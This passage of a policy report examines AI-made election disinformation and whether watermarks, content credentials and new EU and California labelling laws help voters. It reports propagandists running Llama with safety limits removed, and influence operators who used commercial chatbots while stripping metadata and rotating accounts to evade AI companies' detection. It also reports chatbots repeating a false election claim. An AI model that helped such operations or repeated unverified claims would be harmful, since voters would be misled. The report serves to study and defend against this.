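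The researchers who linked the video to Russia relied on how it was made and who spread it. An official can do some of this without any mark by finding the earliest post and checking the account's age, its stated location, and which accounts shared the post first. If the candidate video first appeared on a month-old account and the same few influencers picked it up, that would be better evidence of an operation than a missing credential.

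A provenance label on a video also does not reach people who get the video's claim from a chatbot. Almost a day after the Texas video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its claim to users who asked about the candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview repeated it too, citing sources that did not mention it. The article attributes this to a shortage of reliable reporting on new claims, which gives false stories a head start.

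The same operation, Storm-1516, may target France's 2027 presidential election next. OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes its deepfakes and manipulated voices aimed at Raphaël Glucksmann, who hopes to run. French officials have months to find out which tools made them, whereas officials in Texas had two weeks.

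### Fake news sites and plain text

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that an operation avoids commercial AI. The security company, which calls Storm-1516 CopyCop, counted at least 300 new websites from the network in 2025. Most posed as nonexistent local news outlets. The company thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

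The network fills the sites with real news rewritten by AI. Recorded Future found that the network was probably using two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 model with the safety limits removed. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers. One article still ended with the model's note about its "rewrite" of the original text, which is the closest thing to an AI mark that investigators found.

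Much of the AI text is filler. Of 35 sites aimed at the US, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or drawn mentions on social media, while the other 29 republished rewritten news. Labelling every rewritten article would expose the filler but not a forged letter or a made-up interview. Recorded Future's evidence about Llama covers only text and does not identify the tools behind the network's deepfakes, so it does not show that Storm-1516 makes its videos with open-weight models.

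The Hungarian operation spread a claim that needed no image, namely that the former wife of the opposition candidate, Péter Magyar, had written a book accusing him of abusing children and animals. She said no such book existed. StopFake's *Grok’s automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation* reports that two posts, one in Russian and one in Spanish, each reached about a million views or more. X's automatic translation helped the Russian one. A publisher's signature on an extract from a real book can't show that another book was never published, and no validator checks whether a book exists.

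Researchers saw two kinds of text operation in Moldova. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* found patterns consistent with Storm-1516 before the September 2025 election, including false stories on invented and impersonated websites. Maitland and Sadeghi, writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *Russia's Latest Target* that bots had falsely claimed NewsGuard had uncovered election fraud in Moldova.

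Signatures could expose pages that impersonate a newspaper known to sign everything, but they do not help with a fictional newspaper, because nobody knows what its genuine articles should look like.

### Free consumer tools

Operation Overload, which floods newsrooms and fact-checkers with fake stories, is the best documented case of propagandists using the kind of tools that add marks. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that the research groups Reset Tech and Check First counted 587 different items in eight months and concluded that AI tools had helped make most of them. The operators used free consumer tools and made several versions of the same story.

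DEV Community's summary of the same article gives the previous year's count as 230 and names Flux as one of the image generators. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, is one of the developers whose watermarks were often missing in the 2025 survey of image generators, so even images made with a consumer tool might not carry a watermark.

Some items are only partly AI-made. Mosolova's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* describes a pro-Russian video whose makers replaced the words in a genuine clip of Alan Read, a professor at King's College London, with an AI voice. An audio watermark might have exposed the voice. A fingerprint search would have worked better, because the university had already published the original clip. Neither would have identified who made the altered version.

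Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which reviewed several known operations including CopyCop and Overload, concluded that AI had made them faster and larger but that quality stayed low. Marks are most useful against this kind of mass production, where operators use the easiest tool and don't care about any single item. However, people may doubt a low-quality fake even without a label, and a platform can remove thousands of near-identical posts without proving that AI made them.

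The celebrity deepfakes that circulated before the US midterms fall somewhere between Overload and the Texas video. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), US intelligence attributes them to Russia. That attribution identifies who ordered them but not which tool made them, and a platform would need to know the tool to look for the right mark.

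### Chinese and Iranian operations

China and Iran were also active in the midterms, but US sources told Bloomberg that Russia was the most aggressive (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). All three have used commercial AI such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns. Officials feared they would do the same for the midterms but weren't sure they had.

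Graphika reported that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, and other pro-China accounts targeted the midterms. Two Six Technologies, which sells analysis of influence operations, found that Russian and Chinese accounts on X use AI to add pictures and translate posts. Readers would learn little about a post from an accurate AI mark on a decorative picture, since many honest accounts use AI pictures too. They need to know that a foreign state runs the account.

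There is less evidence on Iranian operations to test the standard against. In late 2025, Meta removed an Iranian network aimed at English speakers, and it described the network publicly about six months later, according to the newsletter *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026). If a vote had taken place in between, an election authority would have learned of the network too late.

### Fakes that no state is known to have made

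The Slovak recording appeared two days before the 2023 election, when the law restricted news coverage of the campaign. It seemed to show Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Nobody has publicly established who made it or with what tool. Even if the tool had added a watermark, the large platforms had not yet promised to use such marks to label content, and an official would have had only two days to find the right detector.

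In New Hampshire, thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The state's attorney general warned the public the next day, before polls opened. After the vote, the voice-security company Pindrop matched the audio to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, also admitted after the vote that he had ordered the calls. The attorney general's warning did not depend on knowing which software made the audio or who ordered the calls.

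Texas voters saw domestic fakes of Talarico as well as the Russian one. The Republican Senate campaign committee released an 85-second AI video of him with a small on-screen disclosure, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. PolitiFact found that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI content mocking him over several days. Both groups put their names on their work, so voters could learn its source without a credential. But anyone could cut out the disclosure and repost the video anonymously, and a watermark that survived the editing would then be useful.

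Foreign campaigns can't always be distinguished from domestic ones. In a study of elections in four countries, DFRLab (2026) found that foreign campaigns often looked domestic because they built on real local arguments. An AI mark would not help tell them apart, since an image generator would put the same mark on a Russian officer's images as on a local activist's.

### How much of the deception is AI-made

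The largest recent count comes from the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, and covers foreign manipulation worldwide, not only around elections. According to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the EEAS examined 540 incidents in 2025, of which 27% involved AI. About 146 incidents therefore included AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video, and analysts reported none in the other 394 or so.

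As a rough upper limit on what AI marks could do, suppose that each of the 146 incidents depended on a single AI-made file from a tool that adds marks, and that platforms labelled those files at the 61% rate seen in the September upload test. Labels would then appear in about 89 of the 540 incidents, or one in six. At the 33% rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for real deepfakes, labels would appear in about 48, or one in eleven.

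Both assumptions make the marks look more effective than they are, because the AI incidents include plain text and operators can choose tools that don't add marks. But analysts probably missed some convincing fakes. If AI were involved in 54% of incidents, twice the reported share, the first estimate would rise to one in three.

A count based on Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for each other, gives a lower share. Chrysidis and colleagues studied five years of X posts that had these notes. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 11% of the notes mentioned AI-generated content, but only 1% of the posts mentioned it in their captions. The people who wrote the posts almost never disclosed the AI, so a platform that relied on their disclosure would have missed nearly all of it. The five years include a long period before convincing AI video was widely available, which would lower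 the 11% figure.

The share is probably rising for the most active operation, Storm-1516. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for it in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. One story can have dozens of versions, so this is not a count of separate stories. Maitland and Lee (2025) examined 400 false claims about the war in Ukraine in NewsGuard's database and found that covert operations overtook Russia's official state media as the main source in 2025. Storm-1516 was the most prolific of these operations.

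None of these sources gives separate totals for the main kinds of non-AI material, which are staged video, cloned news sites and real footage with a false caption. The cases do show why marks on AI output can't identify this material. An official checking the Pennsylvania video needed to know what a real ballot looked like. For old footage with a new caption, a fingerprint or an original credential with the true date would help.

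X's Community Notes, which users write, flagged fewer than 20% of nearly 200 Storm-1516 fakes, according to a summary of a Bloomberg podcast, Holder and Baker's *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026). Automatically labeling even a third of AI-made fakes would therefore do better than Community Notes did, provided that the operators left the provenance marks in place.

### Tracing operators through commercial tools

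The strongest evidence for regulated commercial AI is that companies keep records of its use. When an influence operation uses a company's service, the company can see the account, the instructions and often the plan.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and targeted the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They looked independent, but investigators linked them all to one account through a shared technical identifier. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work, and banned the account before the network had built a real audience.

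In a second case, a company in Istanbul used Claude to build and sell an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Anthropic's records showed how the system worked, including a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive, details that an AI mark on one of the platform's posts would not have shown.

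OpenAI investigated AI-made social media posts and found a larger Russian operation behind them, which included a website of copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably. It banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. OpenAI also tracked an operation called Stop News, whose YouTube channel had 50 videos with about 255,000 views in total. It found no sign that anyone had reshared or cited the videos more widely.

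These successes came from account records, not from marks in published files. A mark can still start such an investigation, because an outsider can use it to identify which company to ask. A tip from outside researchers led Anthropic to the account used in a Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. An official who found a developer's watermark in the candidate video could similarly tip off that company, and might learn from it who made the file.

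Anthropic found influence operators trying to avoid detection by removing metadata before delivering material to clients, asking its model to make text sound less automated, and using VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts. Operators who run their own models, as CopyCop does for text, leave no records with an AI company.

Evidence from an AI developer can also come too late to help voters. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles, and spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the vote on 28 September 2025. Ordinary readers could not have seen that AI was involved. Anthropic's report covers accounts that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came after the election.

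The public detectors that make marks useful can also be wrong, or at least misleading. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran politicians' pictures through Google's SynthID detector, which reported that five were "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied using AI, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. An election authority that announced one of those results during a campaign would have accused a politician of faking a picture that was apparently real.

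### What these cases leave out

The counts above include only the operations that investigators found. AI companies find people who use their services, and researchers who watch social media find campaigns that are large, careless or repetitive. Both could miss a patient operation that ran its own video model and published one good fake. The counts could therefore understate AI use and overstate the share of operators who use commercial tools.

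Investigators also choose which countries to examine. The EEAS count leaves out American and Israeli operations by design, according to the *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor*. The EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, which leaves almost two-thirds without a named state. Russia's dominance in the table above may partly reflect how many people study it.

The US system for spotting influence operations weakened before the midterms. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes less cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. A state election office that once received warnings from federal analysts may now have to find fakes itself, so fewer reported cases would not necessarily mean fewer operations.

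Effects on votes are even harder to measure. Magyar won in Hungary despite the attacks on him, but nobody knows how he would have done without them. View counts don't measure the effect either, because they include bots, repeat views and people who scrolled past after a second.

The Clemson team measured something narrower, in a study that Linvill and his co-author Patrick Warren discussed with Jackson and Hendrix. They chose 11 Storm-1516 stories that falsely accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of buying luxuries. Each had a keyword that people had almost never used with his name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". For each story, they calculated

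share = posts on X with "Zelenskyy" and the keyword / all posts on X with "Zelenskyy"

The share averaged about 8% in the week after each story appeared. It had been close to zero before, so the researchers could attribute almost all of the rise to the operation. The method needs only counts of posts, which are easier to obtain from X than the posts themselves.

Posts that mock or debunk the yacht story also contain the keyword, so the 8% measures attention, not belief. Linvill argues that attention is the operation's real aim, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they think. If he is right, a correct "AI-generated" label could help the operators by setting off more argument about the video. An official who exposes the candidate video as a fake should therefore state the finding briefly and avoid republishing the clip.

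## Examining elections where labels or credentials were in use

In recent elections, political parties left most of their AI content unlabelled, and the few election bodies that signed genuine pictures struggled to keep the signatures readable. Provenance schemes ought to work most easily for these groups, because they publish under their own names, unlike covert operators, and anyone can complain to a regulator when they break a labelling rule.

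### AI content in party campaigns

*Artificial Elections*, a report by the platform-auditing research group AI Forensics, examined the official accounts of all parties and coalitions during France's 2024 European and legislative elections. It found 51 uses of AI images on Facebook, Instagram and X, mainly in messages against the EU and immigration. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of them. Euronews (2024) noted that the study left out candidates' personal accounts and supporters' posts, so the true number was probably higher.

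AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the method for the French municipal elections. The researchers collected posts from the official accounts of competing parties on five platforms between 14 January and 14 March 2026. Most of the AI content still had no label, even when it contained a watermark such as SynthID. In those cases the watermark was still present and readable, but neither the party nor the platform told viewers about it.

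AI Forensics' *Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025) covers a narrower group of posts. On 26 May 2025, six days before the second round of Poland's presidential election, its researchers searched TikTok for election hashtags, using an account with no viewing history and a connection that appeared to be in Poland. The results led them to seven accounts that alleged election fraud. They analysed more than 1,200 posts and examined 23 of the fraud posts in detail. Four of the 23 used AI images, and none of the four had an AI label.

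The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports on a broader count for the Dutch municipal elections. In the first ten days, researchers followed parties and candidates in 30 municipalities, national party accounts and some influencers.

| Election | Posts checked | Share of AI posts with a label |
|---|---|---|
| France, European and legislative, 2024 | Official party accounts | None of 51 |
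| Poland, presidential, 2025 | TikTok posts alleging fraud | None of 4 |
| Netherlands, municipal, 2026 | Parties, candidates and some influencers | About 10% of 192 |
| France, municipal, 2026 | Official party accounts | Less than half |

The Polish figure is weak evidence. If TikTok had been labelling half of all AI posts, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four posts had no label. The true share may be about half. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025 and found labels on around half of TikTok's AI content. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts had one. The French figure for 2024 is stronger. If each image had an independent 6% chance of getting a label, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 51 had no label.

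None of the four counts shows how well the EU's disclosure duty for deepfakes works, which took effect in August 2026. The duty covers only content that could pass as real, so it would not cover the cartoons that French parties made with AI alongside realistic pictures. An unlabelled cartoon is unlikely to convince anyone that the event it shows took place.

The Polish audit also looked at TikTok's election information labels, which direct viewers to reliable sources and do not indicate whether AI made a video. AI Forensics reports in *Code of Practice on Disinformation* that 78% of the 23 posts had no such label. TikTok showed the labels only to people in Poland, so Polish voters abroad did not see them. An election official checking the labels from within Poland could miss this gap. TikTok did much better with reported posts, dealing with more than 80% of flagged content, according to figures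 from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that AI Forensics cites.

A party can also disclose its use of AI without losing the effect it wants. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the official account of the ruling Fidesz party posted a video of a girl mourning a father supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine. The caption admitted that the video might be AI but added that war was truly horrific, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). An accurate AI label would have added little to the caption, and the video's message did not depend on the girl being real.

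### The 2024 AI Elections Accord

Twenty technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord in February 2024, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Adobe, TikTok, OpenAI, X and Truepic, which makes tools for signing photographs. The signatories agreed to work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and to try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms.

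Some of this happened. OpenAI's image generator was already adding Content Credentials, and Truepic acknowledged at the time that detection tools would be needed for images whose credentials had been stripped. But a few months after the signing, the French audit found 51 unlabelled images on three platforms, all owned by signatories. Nobody has established whether those images had readable marks when the parties uploaded them, so the fault could lie with the image tool, the party or the platform.

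The later upload tests remove that doubt, because the testers knew which tool had made each file. In Indicator's October 2025 results, platforms labelled a third of AI uploads. Indicator's *Fake images of an X feature that hasn't launched* says these results raise serious questions about how the companies carried out a "signature effort". Four of the five platforms Indicator tested belonged to companies that had signed the Accord.

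The companies could fairly reply that they promised only to work towards marking content, and that platforms have improved since. But a promise worded so loosely gives an election authority almost nothing to enforce. It also doesn't cover political parties, which posted the French images.

### Arizona's signed photographs

Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, runs the state's elections. On 13 January 2025 his office announced that it had used Microsoft's tools to sign photographs of the state legislature's opening day with content credentials, and Truepic's technology to display them. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025) reproduces the announcement, in which Fontes compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos". He planned to encourage other leaders to use them.

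The office warned voters that the pilot would not end deception and that official media would not always have credentials. But it also said that voters who saw valid credentials on its media "can be assured that the content they are consuming is authentic", which C2PA does not guarantee.

One of the pilot's images passed validation in January 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the unchanged file failed in two public checking tools a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

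C2PA says that manifests remain valid after their certificates expire, but this requires a trusted time-stamp. Without one, a validator can check the certificate only against the current date, so the signature fails once the certificate has expired. That may be what happened in Arizona, though a change in the list of authorities that the tools accept could also alter the result.

The failure is more serious for election records than for pictures of a ceremony. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and that broadcasters must keep political advertising files for two years. If an office signed a video of its ballot count in the same way, the credential could stop working while the office still had to keep the video. A lawyer contesting the result could then show a court an official recording that a public tool rejects.

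In June 2025, five months after the announcement, hackers broke into the office's website and replaced photographs of candidates with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, according to Arizona PBS's *Adrian Fontes on hacking of website, cybersecurity measures* (2025). Officials presume that the hackers were Iranian. The office removed the pictures as soon as it discovered them, and people could tell without credentials that the pictures were wrong.

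Credentials would have been more useful against a subtle change, such as swapping the photographs of two little-known candidates, because a checker could have noticed that the portrait lacked the office's signature. But a website displays credentials with code on its own pages, and an attacker who can replace the photographs may be able to replace that code too. Checking the picture with an outside validator avoids this problem, but few voters would think to do that on an official website.

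### Observers in Venezuela and newsrooms in Mexico

The Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, tried using signed photographs during Venezuela's 2024 election. Ingo Boltz, who worked on the mission, describes the results in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*.

The Center put two apps on observers' work phones, a commercial C2PA app and a free one developed by human rights groups, and trained the observers to use both. Observers still often used the phone's ordinary camera, especially when they were in a hurry, because a signing app could take too long to start. Some apps also needed an internet connection or limited the length of videos.

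When observers sent a signed picture through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, the app removed the credential. Saving the picture to an iPhone's camera roll also removed it. Email attachments and most cloud storage preserved it. Of the social networks the Center considered, only LinkedIn and TikTok kept and displayed any of the credential data in 2024.

Microsoft's and Adobe's sites for checking credentials also displayed warnings that credentials from the free app had an "unknown" origin, because the app's certificate was not on their lists. A voter who checked a genuine photograph could therefore have become more suspicious of it.

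Boltz's account also gives a reason to doubt the value of signing pictures after they are taken. None of the apps could sign with the Center's own certificate when a picture was taken, and the Center decided not to add its signature later. It reasoned that people who trust the Center would believe a picture without the signature, which wouldn't persuade people who distrust the Center.

That argument holds for a picture on the Center's own website, but it is less convincing for one that somebody else attributes to the Center. A forger could circulate a fake observer photograph of stuffed ballot boxes, and the Center's supporters would want to know whether it was really the Center's. If the Center signs everything it publishes, they can find out, even if the signatures are added late.

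In Mexico, news organisations tried late signing the same year. CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, planned to verify and sign other people's pictures of the June election, and the Mexican agency Obturador trained its photographers to use Microsoft's tools. The German Marshall Fund (2024), which organised the project, called it the first use of these technologies in any election. Its announcement, published two days before the vote, describes the training and the tools but mentions no plan to measure whether viewers noticed the credentials or trusted the pictures more.

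### The 2026 US midterms

Thirty US states had laws on election deepfakes by the 2026 midterms, according to a Public Citizen count reported in Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. Some of these laws require a disclaimer on AI-made political content.

New York has a law requiring political ads to disclose deceptive AI content. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, nevertheless ran a 43-second ad showing a conversation between AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani without mentioning AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, according to the Associated Press report *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). Small text said that Blakeman's campaign had paid for the ad, so viewers could learn who was responsible, which they can't do with most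 covert videos, but they had to work out for themselves that the conversation never happened.

Machine-readable labels did not necessarily help voters who asked a chatbot whether a picture was AI-generated. A month before polling day, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were not checking for the digital labels that California now requires.

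Election officials relied on a simpler form of provenance. NASS (2026), the association of state officials who run most American elections, relaunched a campaign that tells voters to get election information from state and local offices. Despite Arizona's pilot, signing does not seem to have been a prominent part of any office's preparations. Official websites work well for checking polling times and ballot rules, but they help less with a clip like the candidate video, which does not claim to come from an election office.

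### Ukraine's public broadcaster and the problem of proving footage real

Ukraine's public broadcaster has to show that its footage is real while Russia spreads AI-made disinformation about the war. Participants discussed its experience at the Media Provenance Summit, which the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union hosted in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. The Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera reported on the event in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine") (小寺, 2026). Kodera argues that C2PA's role has reversed. Newsrooms once expected its signatures to help them expose fakes, but AI video now looks so real that the harder task is to sign genuine footage.

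This suits a broadcaster facing a hostile state, because it needs no cooperation from the enemy. For television, though, the credential has to last all the way from the lens to the viewer's screen. Kodera lists the gaps:

- Sony released the first camcorder that supports C2PA in 2025, but news crews still use many other cameras.
- Adobe Premiere supports credentials, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to edit reports do not.
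- The station's archive system, video servers and encoders also need to support them.

Small losses at each stage add up. If each of six steps preserved 90% of the credentials that reached it, about 53% would survive all six (0.9^6). Kodera recommends that broadcasters measure this survival rate, sign footage at capture under the organisation's own identity, and require C2PA support when they buy equipment.

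A broadcaster at war would also have to protect its crews, because an enemy could use the places and times in their credentials to find them. Leaving out locations would reduce the danger but make the record less valuable as evidence.

Truepic and Microsoft had already tested photo credentials in Ukraine. PetaPixel's *Truepic and Microsoft are Piloting a New Cloud-Based Photo Authentication Platform* (March 2023) described Project Providence, in which the two companies worked with the Anti-Corruption Headquarters and Pact to document damage to cultural heritage. Truepic presented the pilot partly as a defence against the liar's dividend. Investigators who may need a photograph years later can work with the original file, so social media platforms cannot strip its credential. But the signature must still validate by then, and the Arizona image's signature did not.

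### Genuine pictures that people took for fakes

Labels have also cast doubt on real photographs. When Meta began labelling images in 2024, photographers complained that "Made with AI" appeared on pictures they had taken with a camera and lightly edited. Their software had recorded the use of an AI editing tool, and Meta responded to that record with a label implying that AI had made the whole picture. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July.

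Stanusch and colleagues describe how Meta later decided to treat pictures edited with AI differently from pictures made by AI. Users sometimes have to click to see the label. This protects photographers from unfair accusations, but a less prominent label is less likely to warn people when someone has used AI to add a weapon to a real photograph or remove a person from it.

Full Fact's five disputed SynthID results for politicians' pictures show that the same confusion can start with a public detector.

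People can dismiss genuine pictures as fake even when they carry no label. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had attended, and news crews had filmed the event. A capture credential on the campaign's photograph might have given fact-checkers one more piece of evidence, but the independent recordings were much stronger evidence because no single signer could have faked them all.

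If only one person filmed the meeting, the candidate video has no such support, and a capture credential could matter much more than it would have in Detroit.

### The missing comparison

There is very little evidence that credentials have helped voters. The audits counted labels, and the pilots in Arizona, Venezuela and Mexico tested tools. None compared people who saw credentials with people who did not, or measured whether voters became better at recognising genuine material. Rijsbosch and colleagues found little systematic evidence even on how platforms apply labels. Feng and colleagues' experiment with provenance displays is the closest substitute, but its participants were answering a survey rather than following an election.

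An election office could test credentials by showing people the same set of genuine and altered official pictures, with credentials for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and asking which pictures came from the office. It would learn more this way than by comparing an election that used credentials with one that did not, because the candidates, platforms and fakes would also differ between elections. If 60% of answers were right without credentials, the office would need about 350 people in each group, each judging one picture, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. The test should include pictures whose credentials a platform had stripped and at least one genuine picture with an expired certificate, because voters will see both.

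## Choosing rules that still work when some refuse

The EU and California both began requiring marks on AI output on 2 August 2026, although nobody has yet measured whether credentials help voters. California chose that date to match the EU's, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Platforms, election authorities and lawmakers deciding what else to do should start with these laws, because they determine which marks law-abiding people's files will carry.

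### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and give people a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly disclose that a deepfake is AI-made. The provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty, because viewers would need a tool to find it.

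The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret these duties but do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a mark should withstand ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible. A company whose watermark fails against a new removal tool may therefore still have complied. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

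Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). If an older tool made the candidate video in October 2026, the tool's provider may not yet have been required to mark it.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies if they offer an AI system in the EU, and generally if people use its output there. A foreign deployer who posts a deepfake on the open internet, foreseeing that it will reach the EU, must label it. On paper this could include a Russian propaganda agency, but a fine would have little effect on an organisation with no assets in Europe. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could argue that it is exempt.

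Under the guidelines, an open-source image generator with its own interface must mark its output, but a downloadable model file on its own falls outside Article 50. The Commission only encourages the model's developer to build marking in. MiniMax H3 could therefore reach European users as a model file without built-in marking, although a company that built a video service on it would have to mark the output.

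#### Personal use

People who use AI for "purely personal, non-professional" activity don't have to label their deepfakes. Conventus Law reported that, under the Commission's stricter draft in May, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise policy could not claim this exemption. The final guidelines omit that example and list deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and post on social media among the exempt uses.

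Rijsbosch and colleagues think the exemption could cover a large share of social media users. It does not cover volunteers acting on a campaign's behalf or people who regularly earn money from the activity. But an official can't tell from an anonymous post whether its author is exempt, and a covert operator will pose as someone who is. The company behind the tool has to mark the output in either case.

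#### Platforms and the Code of Practice

Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50 of the AI Act, though the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, very large platforms have to reduce risks to elections. The law lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't require them. Its wording covers fakes made with any technology, so it could apply to a conventionally edited video that the AI Act would miss.

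Platforms seem to remove or demote synthetic media much more often than they label it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, counted 153 million moderation decisions that platforms had reported to an EU database under "synthetic media" by April 2026. About 85% were removals, 12% were demotions and 1% were labels. The figures don't show how often platforms label AI content overall, because they include only what platforms reported, and platforms may have acted on posts for other reasons.

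Companies can show they comply with Article 50 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to IPTC, the Code requires signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a free detection service, and tells companies not to remove existing marks from files their systems transform. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in each file that indicates which detector to use. The election official would then not have to try every company's tool.

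By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and Resemble AI. xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax were not on the list. They still have to obey Article 50 where it applies to them, but regulators may ask them for more evidence.

When Meta signed, it warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Meta has a commercial interest in fewer rules, but the labelling experiments on true claims give its concern some support.

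### What California requires

California's law reaches further than the EU's because it also covers platforms, sites that host models, and camera makers. California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* sets these dates:

- **Since 2 August 2026**, developers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California must put hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer a free detector.
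- **From 1 January 2027**, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and show users what they find.
- **From 1 January 2027**, hosting sites must not knowingly offer AI systems that don't add the required marks.
- **From 1 January 2028**, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden provenance marks in what people record.

LexBlog points out that the developers' duties don't cover text. Developers' licences must also require other companies using their systems to preserve the disclosures. This addresses a problem found in the 2025 survey of image generators, where many services that used someone else's model had dropped the model's mark.

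The platform duty covers mass messaging services and search engines as well as social media, according to Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*. Covering messaging matters because messaging apps removed the Carter Center's credentials in Venezuela. Platforms must let users view or download the provenance data instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. It is unclear whether the law counts China's mandatory label, a national standard little used elsewhere, as standard data.

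A hosting site is any site that lets a California resident download a model's code or weights, even for free, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The word "knowingly" gives hosts some protection when an uploader lies to them, but it also means a host that doesn't test models may learn of a missing mark only when someone complains.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* says devices must record provenance by default, with civil penalties of $5,000 per violation. Defaults matter because few people change them. The penalties are small for a large company, since a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million even if every day counted as a separate violation.

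The two laws apply to the main non-adopters as follows:

| Non-adopter | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer | Must mark output if it offers the system in the EU, and generally if people use the output there | Must mark output if its system is available in the state and has over a million monthly users |
| Publisher of a bare model file | Encouraged to build in marks | Hosting sites must not knowingly offer unmarked systems from 2027 |
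| Person running a downloaded model | Must label deepfakes made for professional use | No duty under this Act |
| Platform | Encouraged to keep marks; may choose labels to reduce risks | Must read, show and keep standard marks from 2027 |
| Device maker | No duty under Article 50 to sign recordings | Must offer provenance marks from 2028 |

### The caller ID precedent

American phone companies already run a signing scheme that has to work with foreign networks that may not take part. Callers can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, so US regulators required large phone companies to start signing calls by the end of June 2021. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, has three levels:

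- **A:** the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number.
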